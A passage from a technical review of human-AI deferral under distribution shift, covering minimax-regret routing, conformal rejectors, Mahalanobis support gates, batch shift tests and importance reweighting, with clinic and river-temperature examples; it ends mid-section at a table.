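largest regret from keeping = U_H − c − L_M

largest regret from deferring = U_M − L_H + c

Deferring has the smaller of the two when

(L_H + U_H)/2 − (L_M + U_M)/2 > c

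Minimax regret defers when the midpoint of the human's accuracy interval exceeds the midpoint of the model's by more than the charge c. The worst-case rule uses only the lower ends and defers when L_H − c > L_M. The table applies both rules to a model whose accuracy is between 0.50 and 0.97, with c = 0.02.

| Human's accuracy | Difference between midpoints | Largest regret from keeping | Largest regret from deferring | Minimax regret | Worst-case rule |
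|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 to 0.92 | 0.125 | 0.40 | 0.19 | defer | defer |
| 0.40 to 0.92 | −0.075 | 0.40 | 0.59 | keep | keep |
| 0.55 to 0.80 | −0.060 | 0.28 | 0.44 | keep | defer |

The model is equally uncertain in every row. A doctor with long experience of the new camera might have the first interval, and one who has never worked with its images might have the second. Deferring to the second doctor because the model is unreliable would ignore that the doctor may be less accurate than the model. In the third row, the worst-case rule defers because this raises the guaranteed accuracy, net of the charge, from 50% to 53%, but deferring could lose as much as 44 points.

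The worst-case rule is especially one-sided when only the model's accuracy is uncertain. *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) considers a planner who knows how well people fare under the present policy but has only bounds for a proposed one. Since the proposal's lower bound is below the known figure, a worst-case planner keeps the present policy whatever the evidence. A minimax-regret planner chooses as if the proposal will land at the midpoint of its bounds. For example, if a clinic knows that its doctor is right on 90% of cases and that the model's accuracy is between 87% and 99%, then subtracting c = 0.02 leaves the doctor at 88%. The worst-case rule defers to the doctor to avoid a possible loss of 1 point, while minimax regret keeps the model because its midpoint is 93%.

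Minimax regret therefore does not by itself favor sending cases to people. If a shift widens the model's interval equally in both directions, the decision stays the same. If the interval can widen only downwards, as when the original estimate was close to 100%, the midpoint falls and more cases go to people.

*Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) covers the extreme case, in which a patient's characteristics give no usable information about the risk of illness. If the risk could be anything from 0 to 1, minimax regret gives all such patients the same treatment, chosen by whether a known welfare value is above or below one half. In routing, if the model's accuracy could be anything from 0 to 1, its midpoint is 0.5, so every such case should go to the human if the human's accuracy minus the charge is above 0.5. If the human's accuracy is just as unknown,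 the midpoints are equal, and the cases should go to the model because deferring adds the charge.

Treating the end points of an interval as serious possibilities may be too cautious. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) derives the midpoint rule for a clinician who knows only a range for the probability of illness, then weights the regret in each possible state by how fully that state belongs among the possibilities. The weights can reverse a decision. Suppose the doctor is known to be right on 82% of cases, the charge for deferring is 0.02, and the model's accuracy is between 0.50 and 0.97. The largest regret is 0.30 from keeping the case and 0.17 from deferring, so the case goes to the doctor. If the weight falls linearly from 1 at an accuracy of 0.97 to 0.5 at 0.50, the largest weighted regrets are 0.15 and 0.17, and the model keeps the case. Developers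 would have to justify the weights, since the choice here depends entirely on them.

### Where the intervals come from

To find such intervals for inputs that the source lacks, developers need either target data or assumptions.

Manski shows how to find bounds when some outcomes are missing. For example, a clinic might have 200 photographs from a new camera and confirmed diagnoses for 150 of them, and the model got 138 of those 150 right. The model could be wrong on all of the other 50 or right on all of them, so its accuracy on the 200 photographs is between 138/200 and 188/200, or 69% and 94%. The width of the interval, 25 percentage points, equals the share of missing diagnoses.

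If the doctor is right on 90% of the photographs and deferring carries a penalty of 0.02, the minimax-regret choice is to defer, because the midpoint of the model's possible accuracy, 81.5%, is below the doctor's 88% after the penalty. If the developers assume that the unconfirmed photographs are like the confirmed ones, the model's accuracy is 138/150, or 92%, and the model should keep them. The developers can't test this assumption with the data they have, and it fails if, for instance, healthy patients are less likely to return for a second examination.

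More evidence can narrow the interval. Suppose a second clinic with the same camera finds bounds of 86% and 98%, and the developers have good reason to believe that the model is equally accurate at both clinics. Its accuracy must then lie in both intervals, between 86% and 94%. The midpoint rises to 90%, and the model should keep the cases. (Real bounds would also have to allow for sampling error.)

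### Splitting cases between the two

A clinic with many cases of the same uncertain kind can send some to each party. Manski gives the split that minimises the largest regret. For routing, the share that should go to people is

share deferred = R_keep / (R_keep + R_defer)

where R_keep and R_defer are the largest regrets from keeping everything and from deferring everything. In the first row of the interval table, the share is 0.40/(0.40 + 0.19), or 68%. This lowers the largest regret from 0.19 to 0.13. In the second row, people should take 40% of the cases, which lowers it from 0.40 to 0.24. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) gives the general result: the largest regret after the best split is R_keep · R_defer / (R_keep + R_defer), which is always less than either regret alone.

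Splitting protects against being wrong about every case, but it increases the average loss. If both accuracies in the first row are at their midpoints, deferring everything has a loss of 0.16 and the split has a loss of 0.19. A random split also gives the clinic the data it needs for inverse probability weighting, so it can measure both accuracies and stop splitting once it knows which is higher.

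### When the scores carry no information

After a shift, a rejector's scores may no longer say anything about who is more likely to be right. Let Δ be the human's average advantage over the model in the target:

Δ = E_target[ acc_H(x) − acc_M(x) ]

If the average advantage is Δ at every score, the rejector cannot find cases that need the human more than others do. Deferring a share b of the cases then changes the expected loss by

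b · (c − Δ)

The loss is linear in b, so it is lowest at one end of b's range. People should take every case if Δ is greater than c, and none if it is less. Some experiments on unfamiliar inputs have ended in full deferral.

For example, suppose the human is right on 90% of cases and the model on 80%, with c = 0.02. Deferring every case lowers the loss from 0.20 to 0.12. If people can take only 30% of the cases, the loss is 0.176, and choosing those cases at random works as well as using the rejector. When the aim is to minimise expected loss, partial deferral helps only in this situation, where people are better on average but there are too few of them to take every case. If the human is right on only 81% of cases, the accuracy gain of 0.01 is smaller than c, so every deferral raises the loss.

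A rejector that loses its information may therefore need to defer less. In the next example, the human is right on 90% of all cases and c = 0.02. In the source, the rejector flags 20% of cases. The model is right on 70% of the flagged cases, 97.5% of the rest, and 92% overall. In both versions of the target, the flags are random.

| Policy | Loss in the source | Loss in the target, model right on 92% | Loss in the target, model right on 85% |
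|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| Defer the flagged 20% | 0.044 | 0.088 | 0.144 |
| Defer everything | 0.120 | 0.120 | 0.120 |

Each column has a different best policy. If the rejector's flags are useless but the model is still more accurate than the human, the clinic should stop deferring rather than defer more. If the model's accuracy has also dropped to 85%, deferring the flagged cases helps a little and deferring everything helps much more.

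Most failing rejectors will probably keep some information. Suppose the score divides the cases into two equal groups, and the human's advantage is Δ + δ in one and Δ − δ in the other. Deferring just one group is best only while δ is larger than the gap between Δ and c. As the score weakens, δ shrinks, and once it falls below that gap, the best policy is to defer either every case or none.

Choosing between deferring every case and deferring none requires only the human's average advantage over the model, which is easier to estimate than a new rejector. If developers obtain the correct answer and the human's answer on 400 randomly chosen target cases, and only the human or only the model is right on about 15% of them, the standard error of the estimated advantage is about 2 percentage points. That is enough to detect an advantage of 8 points, but not to tell whether an advantage of 3 points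 really exceeds a deferral charge of 2 points.

### Calibrated confidence on both sides

Even if a model and a person both know how confident to be, they are not guaranteed to divide the cases well without a reliable rejector. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) studied fixed rules that turn the calibrated probabilities of two or more parties into a yes-or-no answer. They proved that any such rule that never does worse than the least accurate party must, in effect, always follow the same party.

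This can happen when a rule follows whichever is more confident, the model or the doctor. In this constructed set of 140 photographs, each gives a probability of disease.

| Photographs | Model's probability | Doctor's probability | Diseased eyes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 90 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 30 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 12 |

The model and the doctor are both calibrated. Of the 100 photographs to which the model gives a probability of 0.9, 90 show disease, and of the 40 to which it gives 0.3, 12 do. The same is true of the doctor. Each makes 22 mistakes alone, an error rate of about 16%. But when they disagree, the more confident one is always wrong, so following the more confident one leads to 32 mistakes, or about 23%.

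The theorem is about guarantees, so it doesn't imply that such rules usually fail. It also leaves an exception when a calibrated party gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1, because that party is then always right and the other can safely accept its answer. Peng and colleagues suggest that one party could decide most cases while the other overrides only obvious mistakes.

Otherwise, a router needs data on how the model and the doctor perform on the same cases, and a learned rejector gets that data from the source domain. If their errors overlap differently in the target domain, calibrating each separately on target cases won't fix the routing.

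### Conformal rejectors

An ordinary rejector must either defer or not, even when it has little basis for the choice. In *Learning to Defer with an Uncertain Rejector via Conformal Prediction*, Fang and Nalisnick (2026) let the rejector output a set containing "defer", "do not defer" or both. They use conformal prediction, a general method for turning a model's scores into sets that contain the right answer with a chosen probability.

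In a simplified version, developers take calibration cases that the rejector did not train on and record which choice was better on each. They measure the misfit between the rejector's score and that choice, for example as 1 minus the probability the rejector gave the choice. They then set a cutoff so that about 90% of these misfits are at or below it. For a new case, the set includes every choice whose misfit is within the cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.70, if the rejector gives "defer" a probability of 0.90, the set contains only "defer". If the probability is 0.55, the misfits are 0.45 and 0.55, and the set contains both choices.

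A set can also be empty. With a cutoff of 0.40, neither choice in the second example would qualify. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, treat an empty set and a set with both labels as rejections in two-class problems. They also distinguish coverage, which here means how often the sets contain the right answer, from the error rate on accepted cases. If 90% of the sets contain the better choice, 60% contain one choice and 40% contain both, then all the errors are in the one-choice sets, and the rejector is wrong on 10 out of every 60 of those, or about 17%.

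Fang and Nalisnick use the uncertain sets for abstention and for consensus. With abstention, the system gives no answer when it is unclear whether the model or the human should decide. With consensus, it can consult both and accept an answer only if they agree. In tests on tasks ranging from image classification to hate speech detection, they found that using the rejector's uncertainty in these ways led to safer decisions. An earlier workshop version of their paper reported improvements over the usual rejector on CIFAR-10.

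Both methods leave some cases unanswered, and a consensus rule uses a person's time on all the uncertain ones. Its benefit also depends on the model and the human making different mistakes. Suppose that in a two-class task the model is right on 70% of uncertain cases and the human on 80%. If their errors are independent, they agree on 62% of the cases and are both wrong on about 10% of those. If a shift such as heavy blur causes both to err on the same 15% of cases, they agree on 80% and are both wrong on about 19% of those, only slightly below the human's own error rate of 20%.

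Conformal prediction can also be applied to the classifier. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (Bary, Macq and Petit, 2025) keeps the model's answer when the set of plausible labels contains only one. If there are several, the case goes to the expert who has been best at telling those labels apart. The method needs no trained rejector. On images of skin lesions, it used 840 labels from each simulated expert, compared with 8,000 for the learned methods, and was more accurate than all of them with two of the three classifiers tested.

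A prediction set with several labels shows that the model is unsure, but the best available expert may be no more accurate. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) accounts for this by adding the cost of review and the human's error rate to a conformal method and deriving break-even thresholds for deferral.

The guarantee behind all these methods requires exchangeable data, meaning that calibration cases and new cases could be swapped without changing their joint distribution. Bary and colleagues require this of both the calibration data and the data used to assess the experts. The cutoff is a percentile of the calibration misfits, so it depends on the mix of cases in that sample. Suppose the sets contain the better choice for 95% of familiar photographs and 45% of unfamiliar ones. If 10% of the calibration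 photographs are unfamiliar, the average is the promised 90%. If half of the target photographs are unfamiliar, the average falls to 70% with the same rejector and cutoff.

The sets may not widen on unfamiliar inputs either. A network can give "defer" a probability of 0.05 on a photograph unlike any in its training data, and the conformal rejector will then output only "do not defer". Calibrating on labelled photographs from the new clinic restores the average guarantee there, but if most of the clinic's photographs are familiar, the sets can still be wrong on many of the unfamiliar ones.

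## Sending unfamiliar inputs to people

A rejector is least reliable on inputs unlike any in its source data, and its score may not reflect this. A support gate measures how far each input lies from the source data. If the distance exceeds a set cutoff, the gate overrides the rejector and sends the input to a person. The gate needs no labels from the target, so a clinic can use it from the first day with a new camera.

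### How a support gate works

The distance has to take account of how features vary together. The gate that Yu and colleagues built for their river system uses the squared Mahalanobis distance:

d(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the list of an input's features, μ is their average in the source data, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. Suppose a river's flow and water level have a correlation of 0.9. If both are two standard deviations above average, the distance is 4.2. If the flow is two standard deviations above average and the level is two below, the distance is 80, because the combination is very unusual even though each feature is as far from its average as before.

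Yu and colleagues set the cutoff at the distance that 5% of the training cases exceed. For two features with a bell-shaped distribution this is about 6, so the gate would flag only the second day. It would also flag about one case in 20 when nothing had changed.

The simplest gate sends every flagged case to a person. Yu and colleagues instead raise the estimated risk. If r̂(x) is the rejector's estimate of the chance that the model is wrong, the system uses

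r̃(x) = r̂(x) if d(x) is within the cutoff, and max(r̂(x), ½) if it is beyond

A risk of one half means complete uncertainty about whether the answer is right. The system then compares costs as usual to decide who gets the case. With a perfect reviewer, it defers every flagged case on which an error would cost more than twice as much as a review. In the river example, a miss costs 100, a false alarm 3 and a review 1, so the system defers every flagged case. If a false alarm cost only 1.5, a flagged "too warm" prediction with an estimated risk below one half would have an expected cost of 0.75, less than the cost of a review, and the model would keep it.

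### What a flagged case can cost

Once a case goes to a person, the model's errors no longer matter. Yu and colleagues prove that the expected cost of a deferred case is at most

review cost + (1 − a) · (cost of the worse error)

where a is the reviewer's accuracy. The bound holds however bad the model is on the new inputs, but it rises quickly when the reviewer makes mistakes. The table compares it with the actual expected cost at two rivers, using the same penalties.

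| Reviewer's accuracy | Bound | Half of days too warm | No days too warm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 95% | 6 | 3.58 | 1.15 |
| 90% | 11 | 6.15 | 1.30 |
| 80% | 21 | 11.30 | 1.60 |

The bound covers only cases that the system defers, and with a fallible reviewer the risk floor doesn't guarantee deferral. Suppose the model predicts "too warm" on a flagged day and the reviewer is right 95% of the time. A wrong "too warm" prediction costs 3, so the expected cost of keeping it is at most 3. The model gives such a day at least a 50% chance of being too warm, so the system estimates that a review would cost at least 3.58, mainly because the reviewer might clear a day that is too warm. The system therefore keeps every "too warm" prediction, flagged or not.

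That estimate relies on the model's own probability, which is unreliable on a flagged day. If the new river is never too warm, a review actually costs 1.15, and each false alarm that the system doesn't send for review costs 3. Developers who want every unfamiliar case to reach a person should make that an explicit rule instead of relying on the floor.

### An early test on digits

In *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams*, Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues (2023) tested an outlier detector on systems that choose actions, such as which price to offer a customer. They first trained a model and a router together on records of past decisions, which show only the result of the action taken. They then put the detector in front of the router, so that flagged cases go straight to a human and the router handles the rest.

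One experiment used two sets of digit images, one handwritten on a clean background and the other photographed in the street. Naming a digit correctly earned a reward of 1, and consulting a human reduced the reward by 0.05. A second experiment used sentences from biomedical journals that five crowd workers had annotated, with the training and test sentences chosen to differ. A third used artificial data with two features, one of which had a different average in training than in testing. The table shows the total rewards.

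| Test | Human alone | Model alone | Ordinary router | Gated router |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean digits, tested on street digits | 43,066 | 6,083 | 19,912 | 43,066 |
| Trained on street digits, tested on clean digits | 34,835 | 30,098 | 35,109 | 35,120 |
| Journal sentences, smallest training set | 425 | 347 | 327 | 425 |
| Artificial data, mildest shift | 1,821 | 5,090 | 5,322 | 5,253 |
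| Artificial data, largest shift | 1,821 | 2,555 | 2,654 | 2,978 |

On street digits, the gated router matched the humans' total reward by sending them every image. Raising the penalty for consulting a human from 0.05 to 0.10 lowered that total by 3,513, which implies about 70,000 test images. The model was therefore right on about 9% of them, no better than guessing among ten digits, and the humans on about 66%. With a gap this large, the right policy is easy to find, yet the ordinary router lost more than half of the available reward.

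The gate made almost no difference in the opposite direction, where the model was right on about half of the images. Gao and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the gate and the ordinary router at any size of artificial shift, although the gate did slightly worse under the mildest shift and had a lead that looks useful under the largest.

The digit tests used simulated humans. In each run, the experimenters drew the humans' accuracy at random from between 40% and 80% and assumed it was the same on both collections because the images are simple. This is reasonable for digits, but it ignores the possibility that the new inputs are harder for people too. The sentence test used real human answers, and the gated router again sent everything to the humans. In an earlier test with no shift and no penalty for consulting humans, the ordinary router had matched the humans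 by itself, so the shift probably caused its failure.

The experimenters also tuned the gate on target data. They tried different settings of the outlier detector on a small sample from after the shift (150 cases in the sentence test) and kept the one with the highest reward. Tuning lets the model keep unfamiliar cases that it handles well, but it removes a gate's main advantage, which is needing no outcomes from the new site. A team that has 150 target cases with outcomes can also use them to compare the model and the humans directly. On the street digits, 20 cases would probably have been enough to show that people should take every case.

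### Ten unfamiliar rivers

In the river study, Yu and colleagues tested a gate without tuning it on the target. They trained a group of tree-based models to predict whether the Columbia River at The Dalles would be warmer than 18°C, a temperature that can harm salmon. The inputs were daily weather and river measurements, such as flow and water level, from August to November. They trained the models on 1,086 days before 2011, and the main test used 1,208 days from 2015 onwards.

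The rejector was a small model that estimated the chance of an error from six kinds of signal, including the classifier's confidence, the disagreement within the group and the distance from the training data. It was trained on 1,195 days, and the classifier had been wrong on 8.2% of them. On its home river, the rejector ranked errors slightly better than confidence did (AUROC 0.889 against 0.869). But Chow's rule, which uses only confidence, had a lower average loss, at 0.416 per day against 0.567. With these penalties, a "safe" prediction needs review when its chance of being wrong is above 1%, and about 100 errors are too few to estimate such small risks well.

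The experimenters then applied the system unchanged to ten other river stations. They also tested the fixed classifier with two rejectors trained using learning-to-defer losses, including Mozannar and Sontag's loss.

| | Home river | Ten new stations |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's error rate | 7.3% | 33.6% to 82.8% |
| Days deferred by Chow's rule | 31.0% | 8.2% to 35.6% |
| Days deferred by the gated system | 44.0% | 100% |
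| Daily cost of the gated system | 0.567 | 1.00 |
| Daily cost of the learning-to-defer rejectors | 1.048 and 1.310 | 0.850 to 1.354 |

The classifier was wrong 5 to 11 times as often as at home, but Chow's rule deferred a similar or much smaller share of days. This is the failure described earlier, in which confidence stays high while accuracy falls sharply. The gate flagged every day at every station, so people reviewed every day, at a cost of exactly 1 per day with a perfect reviewer. The gate had the lowest cost at eight stations. One of the learning-to-defer rejectors had a lower cost at the other two, on the Clearwater and Snake rivers.

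The gate flagged all ten new stations whether the cutoff excluded 1% or 20% of the training days. At home, moving the cutoff across this range raised the share of flagged days from 1.2% to 16.6% and the daily cost from 0.565 to 0.593. One likely reason the gate flagged every new station is that flow and water level depend on the size of the river, so a much smaller river may look unfamiliar every day, whatever the weather.

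The gate's success at eight stations depends on a reviewer who is always right and can review every day. A reviewer who was right 95% of the time would raise the cost of full review to only 1.15 at the several stations with no days above 18°C in these months, but to 3.58 at a river where half the days were too warm. Workload could also lower accuracy, since the gate more than doubled the share of days under review, and Mou and colleagues name fatigue as one cause of changing reliability.

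On the home river, review improved the system's accuracy only if reviewers were right on at least about 93% of the deferred days. When reviewers were right 70% of the time, taking their mistakes into account reduced deferrals from 44.0% to 36.8% of days and the daily cost from 1.994 to 1.563. The system was still right on only 84.2% of days, compared with 92.7% without review.

A further test at the new stations sent a fixed 10%, 30% or 50% of days to reviewers who were right 80%, 90% or 95% of the time. No method was best in every setting. With 95% accuracy and half the days reviewed, the average daily cost was 1.773 for the gated system, 1.778 for Chow's rule and 1.865 for no review. With 30% of days reviewed, one of the learning-to-defer rejectors did best, at 1.694. Each method had to fill its quota even when a review added more cost than it saved, so the costs would be lower if the quota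 were only a maximum.

When the gate flags every day, the flag cannot help choose which half of the days to review. That choice then depends on the rejector's other estimates, which the gate was meant to replace. At the new stations, the gate was therefore useful only for deciding whether to review all the days or none, and reviewing them all would have required enough reviewers.

The evidence comes from one fairly easy task. A model given only the month was right on 94.1% of days on the home river, more often than the classifier. The reviewers were simulated and made mistakes at random, whereas real reviewers would probably make more mistakes on difficult days.

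### Unfamiliar inputs the model gets right

A gate that flags every input at a new site may send people many cases that the model would have answered correctly. For example, if a new camera makes every photograph slightly brighter, all of them may lie outside the source data, but a classifier that depends on the shape of lesions could be as accurate as before.

*Finding Competence Regions in Domain Generalization* (Müller, Radev and colleagues, 2023) measured how often this happens. The researchers trained image classifiers on several kinds of picture, such as photographs, paintings and sketches, and tested them on a kind missing from training, such as cartoons. Nearly every test image was therefore unfamiliar. They gave each image an "incompetence score" and called the images below a cutoff the classifier's competence region. As in the river study, the cutoff was the value that 5% of source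 images exceed.

Accuracy generally fell as the unfamiliarity score rose. In one example using cartoons, the classifier was right on all nine of the lowest-scoring images and on two of the nine highest-scoring ones. Unfamiliarity is therefore a matter of degree, and a good score can separate images the classifier can still classify correctly from those it can't.

The full comparison covered nine classifiers, nine scores and 32 tasks from six image collections. The table shows median results for two of the scores, the distance to the nearest training images and a Mahalanobis distance, both measured in the classifier's internal representation. The gain is the accuracy on the kept images minus the accuracy on all images from the new domain, in percentage points.

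| Collection | Nearest-neighbour gain | Images kept | Mahalanobis gain | Images kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS (photographs, paintings, cartoons, sketches) | 11 | 66% | 1 | 80% |
| OfficeHome (everyday objects in several styles) | 8 | 82% | 1 | 91% |
| VLCS (photographs from four collections) | 2 | 87% | 0 | 93% |
| TerraIncognita (wildlife cameras) | 32 | 37% | 5 | 62% |
| DomainNet (objects in six styles) | 4 | 85% | −1 | 92% |
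| SVIRO (car interiors) | 4 | 28% | 2 | 20% |

A nearest-neighbour gate would defer the largest shares of images from the wildlife and car-interior collections, but human review could help much more on the wildlife pictures. The gate would defer 63% of these, and the medians imply that the classifier was about 50 points less accurate on the deferred images than on the ones the gate kept, so a person could correct many mistakes. The gate would defer 72% of the car interiors, but the difference in accuracy was only about 6 points, so a reviewer would spend most of the time confirming right answers. Both differences are rough because medians from different runs don't combine exactly.

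The Mahalanobis distance was among the weakest scores, and on DomainNet the model was slightly less accurate on the images this score kept than on the full set. Yu and colleagues used the distance on a short list of physical measurements, where it may work better than in a network's representation. The result still suggests that developers should try several distances on held-out data of their own, such as the data from one hospital or one camera, before choosing a gate.

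Keeping only familiar-looking images often failed to restore the classifier's accuracy on the source data. With the nearest-neighbour score, the median shortfall was zero on PACS and the car interiors but between 6 and 13 points on the other four collections. A deferral threshold that assumes source accuracy on the images kept would therefore send too few images to people.

Müller and colleagues also tried to set the cutoff by accuracy. They used source data to learn how the chance of an error rises with the score, and kept only images whose estimated chance of error was no higher than the classifier's source error rate. This restored source accuracy in most cases but kept few images when the score was based partly on the internal representation. Scores based on the classifier's raw outputs kept more images but often missed the accuracy target, for example on the wildlife pictures.

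The cutoff for deferral should be the distance at which the model's accuracy drops below the human's accuracy minus the charge for deferring. Source data cannot reliably identify this distance, because the human's accuracy and the relation between distance and the model's accuracy may both differ in the target data.

The case for a gate is stronger when new classes appear, because the classifier has no correct label for them. When Müller and colleagues mixed images of unknown classes into the test sets, scores based on the internal representation excluded them better than scores based on the classifier's outputs.

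### Shifts that a gate misses

The model can also get familiar inputs wrong. The table lists changes that can degrade a routing system while a Mahalanobis gate still classifies each input as normal.

| Change | Example | Why the gate does not respond |
|---|---|---|
| A different mix of familiar cases | Rare cases rise from 10% to 50% | The source data include cases like each new one |
| Different correct answers | A new dam releases cold water upstream | Weather, flow and level look the same, but the water is colder |
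| A different reviewer | The doctor no longer receives patients' histories | The photographs have not changed |
| Inputs in a gap between source groups | A camera with settings halfway between two known ones | The distance from the overall average is small |

The first change is pure covariate shift. In the routine-and-rare example, a rejector that overestimated the model's accuracy on rare cases had a regret of 0.125 in the target. Suppose the rare cases make up 10% of the source and are its most distant cases. A cutoff that flags 5% of source cases then catches half of the rare ones. If it also catches half of them in the target, the regret falls to about 0.063. If the rare cases are no more distant than the routine ones, the gate barely reduces the regret.

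The last row shows a weakness of the Mahalanobis distance in particular. If half of the source cases have a feature value near −3 and half near +3, the average is 0, and an input at 0 has a distance of zero even though no source case is near it. A nearest-neighbour distance would flag it.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their gate cannot detect a change in the correct answers when the inputs stay the same, or a change in the inputs that the distance does not capture. Neither kind of gate measures how often each type of case occurs, which requires testing many inputs at once.

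### Testing a batch of inputs

A batch test compares a group of recent inputs with the source data and flags the group if it looks different as a whole, even if no single input is unusual. Five rare cases among 50 photographs might be normal for a clinic, while 25 would be strong evidence of a change.

Many shifts are harmless, so a useful test should respond mainly to changes that could make the model less accurate. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2023), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, look for such changes by trying to train classifiers that contradict the original one on the new inputs. If the source data determine the right answers for the new inputs, it should be hard to contradict the classifier there while still agreeing with it on source data. If contradiction is easy, the source data say little about the new inputs. The test has four steps:

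1. Take a small batch of unlabelled target inputs and train a new classifier to agree with the source labels but to disagree with the original classifier on the batch. The weights in the loss are set so that one more right answer on the source data counts for more than disagreement on the whole batch.
2. Remove the inputs on which the new classifier disagrees, train another on the rest, and continue until there are up to five.
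3. Calculate the share of the batch on which at least one of them disagreed with the original.
4. Repeat the procedure on 100 batches of the same size drawn from unused source data. Sound the alarm if the share for the target batch is higher than in 95 of these.

The fourth step keeps the false-alarm rate at about 5%, and developers can do it before deployment. A variant replaces the share of disagreements with a measure of the uncertainty in the classifiers' averaged predictions. The table shows how often this variant detected three real shifts, with the best result from any older method in brackets.

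| Shift | 10 inputs | 20 inputs | 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A newer version of the CIFAR-10 photographs | 35% (33%) | 56% (52%) | 92% (74%) |
| Tissue slides from other hospitals | 97% (42%) | 100% (62%) | 100% (89%) |
| Heart-disease records from other health systems | 45% (15%) | 88% (51%) | 100% (98%) |

Ten slides were enough to detect the change of hospital almost every time, while detecting the subtle change in the photographs took about 50 images. One older method, which used a form of Mahalanobis distance, detected the change in the photographs in 3% to 5% of trials, no higher than its false alarm rate.

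All three shifts lowered the original models' accuracy, so these figures measure how often the test detects a harmful shift, but not how often it raises a false alarm over a harmless one. The test can miss a harmful shift if the type of model used is too simple to fit the source data while disagreeing with the original model. Training five image classifiers took about two minutes on one graphics processor, which is practical once a day but not for every patient.

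Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2022), in *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, use a signal that takes much less computation, the share of cases on which the model is confident. Before deployment, they choose ten target coverages, from 10% upwards. For each one, they search the source data for a confidence threshold and a lower bound that the true coverage at that threshold should meet with 99% probability. Suppose the model's confidence is above one of the thresholds for 40% of source photographs. If it is above that threshold for only 8 of the next 50 photographs, coverage is 16%, a shortfall of 24 points. The detector averages the shortfalls over all ten thresholds and tests statistically whether the average is too large to be due to chance.

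The method stores only ten thresholds and ten bounds, so the time per check does not grow with the amount of source data. In a simulation with a million source images, a check took less than a thousandth of a second, while the most accurate of the older methods took 95 seconds.

The experiments used windows of 10 to 1,000 images with added noise, rotation, zoom, adversarial changes and other shifts. The table shows, for one standard network, the share of shifted windows that the detector caught when set to accept 95% of unshifted windows. The last row is for a slight zoom that lowered the network's accuracy by only 1.8 points.

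| Images in the window | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All shifts | 16% | 70% | 83% | 80% | 90% | 93% | 99% |
| Slight zoom | 5% | 30% | 57% | 33% | 54% | 69% | 100% |

The rates don't rise smoothly, probably because the experimenters repeated each test only 15 times. A team would need about 50 images to catch most of these shifts and several hundred to catch a small one reliably. A simpler method, comparing the model's average confidence in the window with its average in the source, worked less well than the coverage bounds. With the same network and 1,000 images, its AUROC for telling shifted windows from normal ones was about 0.88 to 0.90, while the AUROC for the coverage bounds was close to 1.

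The coverage detector raises an alarm only when coverage falls, so it misses shifts that make the model wrong but leave it equally or more confident. Routing by a confidence threshold also fails under these shifts, so a clinic that defers by confidence would get more protection from a test that doesn't depend on confidence.

### After the alarm

An alarm shows that the inputs have changed, but not which cases the model now gets wrong or whether people would do better on them. Bar-Shalom and colleagues suggest retraining on fresh data after a simple change and redesigning the model after a more serious one, such as new classes appearing. Either may take weeks, and the clinic has to route cases in the meantime.

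The quickest useful step is to take a random sample of recent cases and get the correct answer and the human's answer for each. If the rejector's scores are no longer informative, the best policy is to defer either every case or none, and the sample indicates which. If exactly one of the human and the model is right on 15% of cases, a sample of 50 estimates the human's average advantage with a standard error of about 5 or 6 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a collapse like the one on street digits, but detecting a smaller difference takes hundreds of cases. Until the results arrive, the clinic has to choose based on what it already knows about its doctors and the new inputs.

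Anyone monitoring for shift also has to plan for false alarms. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run once a day, will sound about 18 times a year when nothing has changed. Requiring alarms on two consecutive days would reduce this to about one a year if the daily results were independent, but it would also slow the response. A clinic that can send every case to its doctors for a day may prefer to act on the first alarm and investigate afterwards.

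Ginsberg and colleagues warn that acting on alarms can also harm the people whose data are unfamiliar. If a test approves a model for two hospitals and rejects it for a third, patients at the third may receive worse care. In one example, they trained a model on pictures of light-skinned celebrities, and the test quickly raised an alarm on pictures of people with darker skin. Sending those people to a human reviewer avoids the model's errors, but if reviewers are scarce, the same group will always wait longest. Ginsberg and colleagues argue that developers should still rely mainly on richer and more diverse training data to make a model reliable.

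## Reweighting source data and what can be guaranteed

After a shift, a clinic may wait months for confirmed diagnoses of its new patients, but it still has labelled source cases and can collect unlabelled target photographs from the first day. Under covariate shift, developers can use both to reset a threshold. They weight each source case by the density ratio w(x), the same factor used to calculate target regret from source data, so that cases more common in the target than in the source count for more.

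### Choosing the threshold again

The target coverage of a threshold t is the share of unlabelled target photographs with confidence of at least t, which developers can simply count. Selective risk requires labels, so it comes from the weighted source cases:

selective risk at t = Σ wᵢ · 1{sᵢ ≥ t} · 1{model wrong on i} / Σ wᵢ · 1{sᵢ ≥ t}

Here sᵢ is the model's confidence on source case i and wᵢ is that case's weight. In an invented example, 10% of the 1,000 source patients and 50% of the target patients are 60 or over. Within each age group, the target photographs are like the source photographs. The weights are therefore 0.5/0.1 = 5 for older patients and 0.5/0.9 = 5/9 for younger ones.

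| Patients | Confidence | Source cases | Errors | Weighted cases | Weighted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60 | 0.95 | 540 | 9 | 300 | 5 |
| Under 60 | 0.85 | 270 | 18 | 150 | 10 |
| Under 60 | 0.70 | 90 | 27 | 50 | 15 |
| 60 and over | 0.95 | 40 | 2 | 200 | 10 |
| 60 and over | 0.85 | 40 | 8 | 200 | 40 |
| 60 and over | 0.70 | 20 | 8 | 100 | 40 |

Adding up the rows at or above each threshold gives:

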